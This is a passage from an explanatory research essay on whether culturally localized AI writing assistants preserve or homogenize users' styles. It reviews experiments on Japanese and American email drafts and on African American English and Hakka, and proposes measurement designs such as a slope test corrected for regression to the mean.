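Sakai and colleagues report the sizes of these four shifts but not their directions. The directions of the two small shifts follow from the combined averages for both groups, which were −2.09 with the direct draft and +2.60 with the indirect one.

People changed very little of the drafts they received, which explains the shifts. On average, 87 to 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. One American's objection to the new data collection, "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change?", appears word for word in the indirect draft.

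### Did the matching drafts go too far?

On average, the adapted assistants hardly moved people toward expected forms. A rise of 0.23 amounts to about one extra marker in every three 150-word emails. The direct draft lowered the Americans' count by a little under one marker per email of that length. The paper reports no test of whether either shift differs from zero. Together, the shifts widened the gap between the two groups by about three-quarters of a marker per 100 words, which is the direction an exaggerated default would produce. But the gap shrank by 3.2 markers when both groups used the direct draft and by 4.7 when both used the indirect one, so the mismatch was a much bigger problem than the exaggeration.

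The indirect drafts were also more indirect than a typical draft. For each situation, three models wrote six drafts, half from Japanese prompts, and the researchers used the one with the most markers. If even those drafts made Japanese writers only slightly more indirect than when they write alone, an ordinary draft would probably make them more direct. The choice of model also matters, since drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 8.08 markers per 100 words for GPT-5.5 and 11.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

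The averages don't show how individuals changed. In the statistical model, each additional marker in someone's unaided score lowered the later change by 0.93. Two Japanese employees who differ by 10 markers per 100 words when they write alone would therefore differ by only about 0.7 with the same draft. In the framework of Thejaswi and colleagues, this corresponds to a λ, or pull to conform, of about 0.93, far above the 0.5 in the invented example.

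That figure is almost certainly too high. A single email is a poor guide to how someone usually writes, and a person who apologizes a lot in one would probably apologize less in the next, with or without AI. This chance variation makes the first email look less relevant than it is, and the researchers had no second unaided email to correct for it. Still, people who keep nine-tenths of the same draft can't differ much. The matching draft seems to have left each culture's average roughly where it was while making the members of each culture more alike, as a default set to the group's average would.

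Counting markers can't show whether people replaced their own expressions with more typical ones. A Japanese employee might apologize to her boss in a way that refers to something they went through together. If she accepts "I sincerely apologize" instead, her score may not change, even though her email has moved toward an expected form.

Participants also did not always prefer the style of their own country. When asked which draft felt more natural or appropriate, 49 percent of the Japanese participants chose the indirect one and 19 percent the direct one, while most of the rest found both equally natural. Among the Americans, 30 percent chose the direct draft, 22 percent chose the indirect one, and 40 percent had no preference. An assistant that chose a style based on nationality would have given about one in five participants the draft that felt less natural or appropriate to them.

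### Distance, order and self-selection

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. Those drafts do produce larger average shifts, but this could be only because they are further from what the writer would have written unaided. For example, if a Japanese writer scored 10 unaided and always moved nine-tenths of the way to the draft she was given, a direct draft that scored 6 would lower her score by 3.6, while an indirect draft that scored 10.25 would raise it by about 0.2, even though she followed both equally closely.

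The reported tests don't settle this. They compare the signed changes under the two drafts, so they would give a significant result even if both drafts had moved people equally far in opposite directions. They do show that the choice of draft made less difference to the Japanese, whose two assisted emails differed by 3.9 markers on average, than to the Americans, whose emails differed by 5.4. The Japanese also kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one (87 and 90 percent), whereas the Americans kept about as much of one as of the other. This may be because, as the researchers suggest, bluntness toward a boss is riskier in Japan than excessive politeness is in the United States. If so, some Japanese participants noticed the mismatch and corrected part of it.

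Task order is a more serious problem for the question of exaggeration. Everyone wrote the unaided email first, so the effect of AI can't be separated from any effect of practice, boredom or growing familiarity with the imaginary boss. Task order can't explain why the two drafts moved people's writing in opposite directions, but it could easily explain shifts as small as 0.23 and 0.53, the ones that would show whether a matching draft goes too far.

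Two other choices probably make the overall effect look larger than it would be in an office. The researchers picked the situations and drafts that gave the strongest contrast in style, and they analysed only people who had asked for a draft both times, which was 97 percent of the Japanese but only 64 percent of the Americans. Some Americans who never asked for a draft said that they wanted to write how they really felt, or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The results therefore leave out the people least likely to write more like a draft. Participants also didn't send the emails to an actual boss.

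An assistant can also adapt to the individual writer instead of her culture. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of texts they wrote with AI suggestions. For cover letters, ownership was about 0.85 points lower than for an email they had written alone, though part of the drop may be because cover letters are less personal to begin with. Basing the suggestions on a sample of the person's earlier writing raised ownership by about 0.43 points, but a greater feeling of ownership doesn't show that the writer kept her own style.

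### Do people want a machine to use their variety?

An assistant that writes an email for someone chooses words she will send as her own. People can object when an assistant answers them in their own language variety, even if their own writing stays the same. Most of the research on such objections concerns African American English.

The largest experiment, reported in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), included 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the vocabulary of LGBTQ+ communities in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant offered to help, in standard English for one video and in the participant's variety for the other. Its offers never contained the answer, so participants had to decide from its wording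 alone whether to rely on it.

The speakers of African American English relied on the standard assistant slightly more often, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more (0.19), found it less frustrating (0.21), and preferred it by a wider margin when they had to choose between the two (0.44). The Queer slang speakers had no clear preference. They found the slang assistant more frustrating but felt more strongly that somebody was there. According to the abstract, both groups relied more on standard English, but for the Queer slang speakers the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

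The comments vary far more than these averages suggest. One speaker of African American English said the assistant's answers "felt more like me talking", while another said it "sounds like a joke". Someone else objected to an AI using such language at all, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. One Queer participant enjoyed being called "diva", while another felt mocked.

GPT-4 wrote the phrases these people heard, and the researchers kept only those that at least four out of five raters recognized as African American English or Queer slang. This removes poor imitations, but it also favours heavily marked phrases over lightly marked ones. For the slang, GPT-4 imitated celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly", one participant complained. Some participants may therefore have rejected the assistant because it used an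 expected form of their variety, and might have liked a more ordinary one.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by varying the strength of the dialect. They had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations in weak, medium and strong African American English. Twelve students rated the results; all had grown up with the variety and used it often. In writing, plain standard English scored best on every quality, including trustworthiness and fitness for the chatbot's role. The strong versions scored worst, and they overdid the dialect, with more than three respellings per turn to imitate pronunciation. Most of the models also produced roughly the same speaker, who the raters said sounded like a young man, although the prompt had asked for a middle-aged woman.

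The result was different when eight students heard the conversations aloud. They preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and they liked it best when the wording was in standard English. A little dialect in the wording also made the voice seem warmer and more like the listener than the standard chatbot, but strong dialect again lowered the ratings. The details are uncertain because the raters were few, all studied at one university, and judged finished conversations they had not taken part in. Still, the pattern fits older research by Liao and He on text chatbots for therapy. According to *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), African American participants in that research preferred a chatbot of their own racial identity more strongly than any other group did. People may welcome a chatbot that seems to belong to their community without wanting it to imitate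 their dialect.

### Authentic, but not always welcome

Better imitation would not remove every objection. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, gave three models real examples of African American English and had them continue interviews and social media posts. The 228 Black Americans who judged the texts, without knowing which were human, found the models' versions about as authentic as transcripts of Black speakers and did not consider them mocking or offensive. This finding is compatible with the complaints about the video assistant, because the judges were reading continuations of somebody's interview or post, where the dialect was already in place. A dialect that sounds right there may sound odd in an offer to help with a quiz.

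In the same project, 104 Black Americans said which variety they would want in seven situations. Most answers favoured either standard English or an option to switch between the two varieties. Standard English was especially popular for email, while more people were happy for a text-message completion tool to detect and follow their variety. These answers support offering a visible setting rather than having the tool guess, provided that people can change the setting for different kinds of writing.

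Interviews show why speakers of the same variety can disagree about whether an assistant should use it. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) asked 13 Black American users to type a piece of gossip as if texting their best friend. An interviewer then had ChatGPT continue the story in the same tone and vernacular. One woman gave the result an "A for effort". Another compared it to Black characters in 1970s films and called it "almost disrespectful" for a machine to carry on what she was saying. She said this was how her community talked and she couldn't identify with ChatGPT in that way. But two men wanted such tools to use African American English because it would make the tools more inclusive.

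The woman who objected most strongly still thought that AI should understand people who use the variety and perhaps answer in it, provided it avoided stereotypes. She would have felt more comfortable if someone from her community had built it. Several participants also complained about the opposite failure, in which autocorrect changed their slang and spelling checkers underlined their names. When one man asked ChatGPT for a dialogue between himself and somebody else, it began with "Hey, dude", and repeated corrections didn't help. Yet participants also valued tools that made their work emails sound professional. The 13 participants were mostly graduates who already used these tools, so percentages based on their answers would not be meaningful, but the answers do show that wanting to be understood is different from wanting to be imitated.

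Speakers of African American English who turn down a dialect chatbot can still use standard English, which they usually write well, as does the chatbot. If the woman in Taipei turns down clumsy or old-fashioned Hakka, her alternative is Mandarin. The Japanese employees write to their bosses all the time, so they could recognize when a draft was too blunt, and some of them seem to have softened it. The woman in Taipei knows too little Hakka to correct a draft this way, so nobody could infer much about what she wants from her accepting one. None of these experiments gave a localized writing assistant to speakers of a minority language, whose habits such a tool could most easily change.

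## How could removal and nudging be told apart by measurement?

In the email experiment, drafts in the writers' own national style barely changed the averages but seemed to make colleagues write more alike. Each person wrote only one unaided email, so it is impossible to tell how much of that was chance. To distinguish removing a pressure from nudging, a researcher would have to follow individual writers, measure how much their writing varies without help, and find out later what they think of the result. No published study seems to have done all of this, so the design below is a proposal. It borrows methods from medicine and economics, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

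### Four groups of writers

Suppose several hundred Hakka speakers each write a message to an older relative without AI. The researcher then randomly assigns the speakers to four groups, and everyone writes a second message on a similar topic. Half of each group gets the two topics in the opposite order, so that a difference between topics isn't mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

| Group | Help with the second message | Purpose |
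|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | To measure how much people's writing varies anyway |
| General | An assistant with no cultural setting | To measure the homogenizing pressure |
| Localized | The same assistant, set to Hakka culture | To measure what localization changes |
| Preserving | The same assistant, made to keep the writer's own cultural markers and add none | To measure the effect of help without an expected form |

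Comparing the localized group with the general group shows how much of the pressure localization removes. Comparing the localized group with the preserving group is more useful for measuring nudging, because both assistants should leave Hakka words in place but only the localized one supplies new Hakka words.

All three assistants should give the same kind of help, such as suggesting changes to a draft. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote both with and without an AI suggestion. Their writing moved toward the suggestion mainly in an analytical task, where the AI supplied a complete answer. The effects were smaller in a creative task, where it offered only a starting point. If the localized assistant wrote whole messages and the general one only corrected them, a researcher could mistake the effect of this difference for an effect of culture.

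The preserving assistant could use constrained decoding to copy the writer's markers, but people also have habits that no list of markers contains. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) offers a way to check for these by training a program to recognise authors from their original writing, then measuring how many percentage points its accuracy falls after an assistant has rewritten their messages. A large fall in the preserving group would suggest that the assistant had kept the Hakka words but removed much else that was personal. The size of the fall also depends on the program and the texts, so it is useful only for comparing assistants under the same conditions.

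The researcher scores each message by its number of markers per 100 words. The list of markers should differ from any list the developers used in training. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes models adapted to Australian, Indian and British English, some of them trained with a dialect-feature score as the reward. That method achieved the highest score on the measure it rewarded. But in an independent count, the Qwen model trained this way produced only 0.87 features per 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.34 for one trained on examples. *DiaLLM* also reports how many different features appeared and how many appeared in one sentence. Both counts would be useful here, since a message that repeats one idiom five times is less rich than one with five different idioms.

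### The slope test

Let b be a writer's score in the first, unaided message, y her score in the second message, and e the expected form, meaning the score of a typical message by the localized assistant. The researcher fits a straight line to all the writers in a group:

y − b = a + s(e − b)

The left side is how much the writer changed, and e − b is the gap between her unaided writing and the expected form. The slope s is the share of that gap that closes. It is the same quantity as λ, the pull to conform in Thejaswi and colleagues' framework, but estimated from real writing.

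The intercept, a, shows where the assistant pulls writers. The line predicts no change for a writer whose unaided score is e + a/s, so that score is the point of attraction. If a is near zero, the point is near e. If e is 6, s is 0.5 and a is −2, the point is 2, and the supposedly local assistant is pulling people toward a much plainer style.

The researcher has to measure e before the experiment, for example by having the localized assistant write each message 100 times without a draft. If she chose e afterwards, she could always find a value that made a equal to zero.

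Here are three writers in the localized group, with e at 6:

| Writer | Unaided score (b) | Gap (e − b) | Assisted score (y) | Change (y − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 2 | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| Jun | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Lan | 10 | −4 | 8 | −2 |

The average is 6 both times, so a study that compared only averages would find no effect. But the range has shrunk from 8 to 4, and every change is exactly half the gap, so s is 0.5 and a is 0.

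Fitting a line through the whole group avoids a problem with the simpler method of calculating a separate s for each person. Researchers who study how people use advice calculate these individual scores and call them the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the score becomes unstable when the advice is close to where the person started. Jun's score would be zero divided by zero. Someone who went from 5.8 to 5.4 would score −2, as if she had strongly rejected the suggestions, when she had changed almost nothing.

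The researcher should also fit separate lines for writers who start above e and those who start below it, because increases and decreases may have different causes. The assistant may have pushed Mei toward a typical Hakka message, or it may have given her words that years of schooling in Mandarin had kept from her. Lan's decrease is hard to explain as release from pressure against Hakka. A single line can hide such differences. If Mei had risen to 4 while Lan stayed at 10, it would give an s of 0.25, which would look like a weaker pull on both writers, even though Lan wasn't pulled at all.

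### How much of the slope is chance?

Part of Lan's decrease may be regression to the mean, which has nothing to do with the assistant. As with the apologies in the email experiment, someone who scores very high in one message will probably score closer to her usual level in the next.

The effect can be very large. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) describes chronically ill members of a health plan who took part in no special programme. The most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in one year, depending on the disease, and only $7,000 to $10,000 in the next. Costs for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. If the plan had enrolled the expensive patients in a new programme, it could have credited the programme with savings that would have happened anyway.

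Linden recommends assigning people to groups at random, because regression to the mean then affects every group equally. One group in the proposed experiment therefore writes unaided twice. If the same line, fitted to that group, gives an s of 0.2, subtracting this from 0.5 leaves about 0.3 as the assistant's effect.

The subtraction slightly underestimates s. In the unaided group, 80 percent of the difference between two writers' first messages remains in their second. With the localized assistant, 50 percent remains. The assistant therefore preserves 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, of the difference that would have remained without it, so the corrected s is 0.375. A method tested in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) gives the same answer. The paper also mentions trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed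 to work best for patients with the highest pressure, a pattern that disappeared when researchers analysed the data properly.

Chance variation moves people's scores toward their own group's average, which may differ from e. In the example both are 6, so this movement looks the same as attraction to the expected form. If the writers averaged 6 but the assistant's typical message scored 10, then with a corrected s of 0.375 and the same amount of chance variation, the uncorrected line would place the point of attraction at 9. A nonzero a may therefore come partly from chance.

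Collecting more unaided writing at the start reduces the problem. If chance accounts for 20 percent of the variation in scores for single messages, it accounts for only about 6 percent when each person's b is the average of four messages. If two messages by the same person were completely unrelated, the line would give an s of 1 even without an assistant.

Stroke researchers have argued for years about nearly the same equation. They compare how much movement patients recover with how much they had lost, and often find a slope, s, of about 0.7. Critics object that the first score appears on both sides of the equation. In *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023) reply that this is only a matter of notation, since a line for the later score, y, against the first score, b, contains the same information, with a slope of 1 − s. They agree that errors in the first score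 can create a false relationship.

The dispute also drew attention to the limits of a scale. In one simulation, researchers generated random scores for patients who could neither get worse nor exceed the maximum, and found a slope of 50 percent. Chong and colleagues consider such limits a real part of recovery. A writer's score cannot fall below zero, so somebody who uses no markers can only stay at zero or use more. The unaided group has the same limit, so comparing the groups accounts for much of its effect. Longer messages also make scores of zero less common.

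*How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* suggests the simpler check of comparing the spread of scores before and after. In the example, the spread halves. But as Chiolero and colleagues point out, the spread can also grow because people change by very different amounts. If some writers welcomed the idioms and others reacted against them, the added spread could hide a pull on everyone else.

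By a rough calculation, 100 writers in each of the four groups would give a margin of error of about 0.15 on either side of the 0.375, which is small enough to distinguish it from zero. But Sutsilvan had only about 1,000 speakers in 2000, so 400 people would be a large share of them. A study of such a small variety would have to use fewer people and have each of them write many messages.

### Does writing follow the suggestions?

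The slope test depends on an imperfect measure of each person's usual style. A researcher can avoid this by randomly varying how strongly the suggestions use the local style. Some people in the localized group would see suggestions with an average of 3 markers per 100 words, and others would see suggestions with an average of 9. If their finished messages averaged 5 and 7.2, the difference of 6 markers in the suggestions would have produced a difference of 2.2 in the messages, or 37 percent as much.

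Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, an experiment on pensions. They had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary balance among 11 products, then showed each employee either a risky or a cautious recommendation from an AI system. About 37 percent of the difference between the recommendations appeared in people's final choices. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect. About a fifth of the participants changed nothing, while those who revised their choices moved about halfway to the recommendation, so the average matched almost no one's behavior. An average s for writers could mislead in the same way.

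If localization only removes a pressure, a person who wants about four markers should write about four whether the suggestions contain six or nine. If the number she uses rises and falls with the number suggested, the assistant is influencing her choice of style, though this doesn't show whether she minds.

### How hard is it to leave the default?

A nudge should be easy to avoid, but it may be easier to avoid in one direction than the other. The researcher could give everyone a suggestion that scores 6, then ask half of them to make it plainer and the other half to make it more local. She would record how long they took, how many changes they made and whether they reached their target. An assistant that reinserts deleted idioms would make plain writing harder, and one that underlines local words would discourage people from adding more.

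Deleting an idiom is usually easier than thinking of one, even with pen and paper. The same people should therefore do a similar task in an ordinary text editor, and only the extra difficulty they have with the assistant should be attributed to it.

Some evidence suggests that people have trouble getting back to their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model-written text to sound more like themselves. They partly succeeded, because the results were closer to their own unaided style than to other people's. But the edited texts still resembled model writing more than unaided writing, and they were closer to other participants' edited texts than to the editor's own unaided text. The study shows that a model's default style can survive a deliberate effort to change it, but it didn't compare how hard it is to move toward a local style with how hard it is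 to move away from one.

### Which version would the writer choose later?

So far the test has used unaided writing as the standard, although Mei might have used more Hakka with better schooling. A fairer standard is what she would endorse on reflection, but nobody can observe that directly.

A researcher could ask people in the assistant groups to revise their first message with their assistant, which gives two versions of the same text. A month later, the researcher corrects the spelling in both, explains any unusual expressions, and asks the writer which of the two unlabelled versions they would send. Some people will still recognise their own sentences, so the choice can't be fully blind.

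Asking writers only whether they are satisfied wouldn't be enough. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who used AI heavily found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they weren't significantly less satisfied with them. Someone may be glad to have finished a message and still feel that it doesn't sound like her.

Months of using an assistant could also change what people like. To check for this, the researcher can run the unaided group's first messages through the localized assistant and ask that group to choose between the versions too. If they prefer the assisted versions about as often as regular users do, familiarity probably isn't the main reason for regular users' preference.

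### Does the change last?

Finally, everyone writes another message without AI a few weeks later. If Mei returns to 2 markers, the assistant changed her message but not her habits. If she stays at 4, she may have learned some Hakka, which could be what she wanted. If Lan stays at 8, she has started to use less Hakka, which she is less likely to welcome.

Contractor and Reyes found no lasting trace of AI use in their experiment with American students. In the first session, detection software flagged AI writing 22.2 percentage points more in the essays of students allowed to use AI. In a later session without AI, the difference was only 0.7 points and could easily have been chance. However, one session is a short exposure, and detection software wouldn't show whether a student had stopped using a regional word. Contractor and Reyes also cite work by Yakura and colleagues suggesting that people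 who encounter language models start to use words typical of the models in speech.

### What would count as removal or nudging?

| Result with the localized assistant | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| People keep Hakka words that the general assistant would have removed. The corrected s is near zero, and stronger suggestions don't change what they write. | It removes the general assistant's pressure |
| People who used few markers use more, and people who used many keep them. Those who changed later choose the assisted version. | It removes an older pressure, such as schooling in Mandarin |
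| People above and below e both move toward it. Their writing follows the strength of the suggestions, and many later choose their own version. | It nudges them toward an expected form |
| People move toward the general assistant's style. | Neither: it homogenizes like any other assistant |
| Neither assistant group differs from the unaided group. | Neither: there was no measurable pressure to remove or add |

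A real result would probably be mixed. If 60 of 100 people chose the assisted version and 40 chose their own, calling the assistant simply helpful or harmful would be misleading. The researcher should report both numbers and look at who the 40 are. If the preserving assistant pleased nearly everyone, there would be little reason to accept the localized assistant's extra influence.

The slope test's serious weakness is that it misses a shift that is the same for everyone. If the assistant added two markers to everyone's message, the scores would rise from 2, 6 and 10 to 4, 8 and 12. The spread would stay the same and s would be zero. Only the higher average, the response to stronger suggestions and the later choices could show that people had been pushed toward a more marked style.

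### Auditing the model alone

Developers can't run an experiment with hundreds of writers every time they update a model. They can examine the model's text much more often, but this shows only what suggestions people are likely to get, not how they respond.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, gave an early definition of caricature for texts in which a model plays a member of some group. The text must be recognisably different from the model's default, which they call individuation, and it must exaggerate the group's defining features at the expense of the subject. Take the story of a quarrel over a phone bill in Accra. The developer collects texts about phone bills with no nationality, texts by a "Ghanaian" with no subject, and texts by a "Ghanaian" about phone bills. A classifier first checks whether the last set can be distinguished from the ordinary phone-bill texts. If it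 can, the developer calculates

exaggeration = (C(group and subject) − C(subject only)) / (C(group only) − C(subject only))

C measures the texts' average position on a scale from words typical of the subject to words typical of the group. A score of 0 means the Ghanaian texts are as much about phone bills as anyone else's, and a score of 1 means they read as if phone bills had not been mentioned.

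When GPT-4 played a nonbinary person talking about computers and electronics, it wrote about identity, but when it played just a "person", it wrote about the subject. Caricature was worst for political and marginalized groups, and for the general, uncontroversial subjects that most everyday writing is about. GPT-4 is old, but this definition of caricature is still useful. Its main weakness is that it compares the model only with itself, so a developer can't use it to find out how Ghanaians write about phone bills.

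A newer measure, from *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026), does use human data. The researchers asked models to answer surveys as people from different countries. For each question, they measured how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries. The score is the models' average distance as a percentage of the average distance for real people. A score below 100 means the models flattened the differences between countries, and a score above 100 means they exaggerated them.

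| What the prompt said about each simulated person | Differences between countries, compared with real people |
|---|---|
| Only the country | 184–501% |
| A profile built from a one-line description | 44–99% |
| Many details of personality, beliefs and daily life | 14–59% |

The most detailed prompts usually came closest to each country's real answers by conventional measures, yet they flattened the differences most in all eight comparisons. This may be partly because the details came from a fixed list unrelated to the country. The top row is more worrying for local defaults because it matches the situation of an assistant that knows only where someone lives. These results come from survey answers, so the exaggeration could be larger or smaller in writing such as letters.

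A model can also score 100 percent and still be wrong. If it attributed Kenya's answers to Germany and Germany's to Kenya, the distances would be the same. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check on direction. Their measure also ignores variety within each country, but a developer could calculate a second percentage for that in the same way. In the earlier example with two groups of three writers, exaggerated defaults would score 175 percent between the groups and 50 percent within them. Together, these figures would be a much clearer sign of caricature than either alone.

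More detailed descriptions don't guarantee variety within a group either. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B played the most conservative and the most liberal people in a simulated population, its answers for both groups clustered around the same middle rating. Eight models showed some version of this problem, and training a model to play particular people made it worse in the two cases examined.

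### Comparing a model with real speech

An audit should also compare a model's version of a language variety with how its speakers talk. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* counted grammatical features per 10,000 sentences in interviews with speakers and in interviews generated by three models.

| Feature | Speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
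|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Multiple negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", perhaps the best-known feature of the variety, and used multiple negatives less than half as often as speakers do. These errors would partly cancel out in a single total for all markers. GPT-4o mini hardly used either feature.

The same study shows why counting markers isn't enough. The researchers read ten invented interviews from each model and found many stories about absent fathers, dangerous streets and escape through basketball or the army. GPT-4o mini used very little dialect but still told some of these stories. Correcting its grammar would have made them sound more authentic without making them less stereotyped. Developers would have to check plots and subjects separately, and blanking out a story's cultural words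 can help reveal a shared template.

### Who can judge the results?

Someone has to decide whether a message sounds natural or stereotyped. Another language model could classify many messages cheaply, but any errors it makes about the culture could make nudging look rarer or more common than it is.

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared model judges with 60 people, five from each of 12 countries. The human raters read 31 short examples of AI behaviour and decided, for instance, whether an answer contained an implicit stereotype. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 underlying questions. Raters in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were stricter than the others about some uses of stereotypes. The model judges' answers varied less between countries than the human raters' did and tended toward a single, middle view. The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.5,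 scored 0.633 for agreement with the local majority, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of this disagreement may come from the human raters. On the same scale, raters from the same country agreed with one another at only 0.280 overall and 0.103 in France, so the majority view of five of them is an unreliable standard. Each country's raters also read examples written for their own country, which may explain part of the difference between countries. The study was in English and mostly about behaviour such as flattery or political bias, so it is indirect evidence about style.

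Models can also label statements as recognised stereotypes in places where local people don't recognise them. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of 728 statements, all recognised as stereotypes somewhere in the world, were recognised in the United States, the Netherlands or China. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13 percent of the statements that aren't recognised stereotypes in the United States, and the small open models rejected between 13 and 21 percent. Prompts in other languages sometimes helped. Mistral's figure rose from 21 to 42 percent when the question about the United States was asked in Chinese.

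This test is unusually hard because every statement in it is a sweeping claim about some group. A model might do better with an ordinary letter. But if it labeled every mention of a local custom as a stereotype, it would count far more nudging in the localized group than in the general group, only because the localized messages mention more customs.

Human judges from outside the culture are likely to make the opposite mistake. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they know little about. An outsider might think a Hakka message full of old idioms is authentic, while a Hakka speaker finds it unnatural. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers who compared machine-written dialogues in their own dialects noticed exaggerated features such as "youse" and the filler "like". Linguists from those communities had already rejected the same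 features as unsuitable for a model's replies.

The judges should therefore come from different parts of the community. An elderly speaker of one Hakka dialect may mark down a teenager's message in another dialect because she has never heard anyone talk that way. Each message should have several judges, including some who share the writer's age and dialect, and the researcher should publish their individual scores. Averaging the scores would mean treating the judges' disagreement as error, when part of it is the within-group variety that the experiment is meant to measure.
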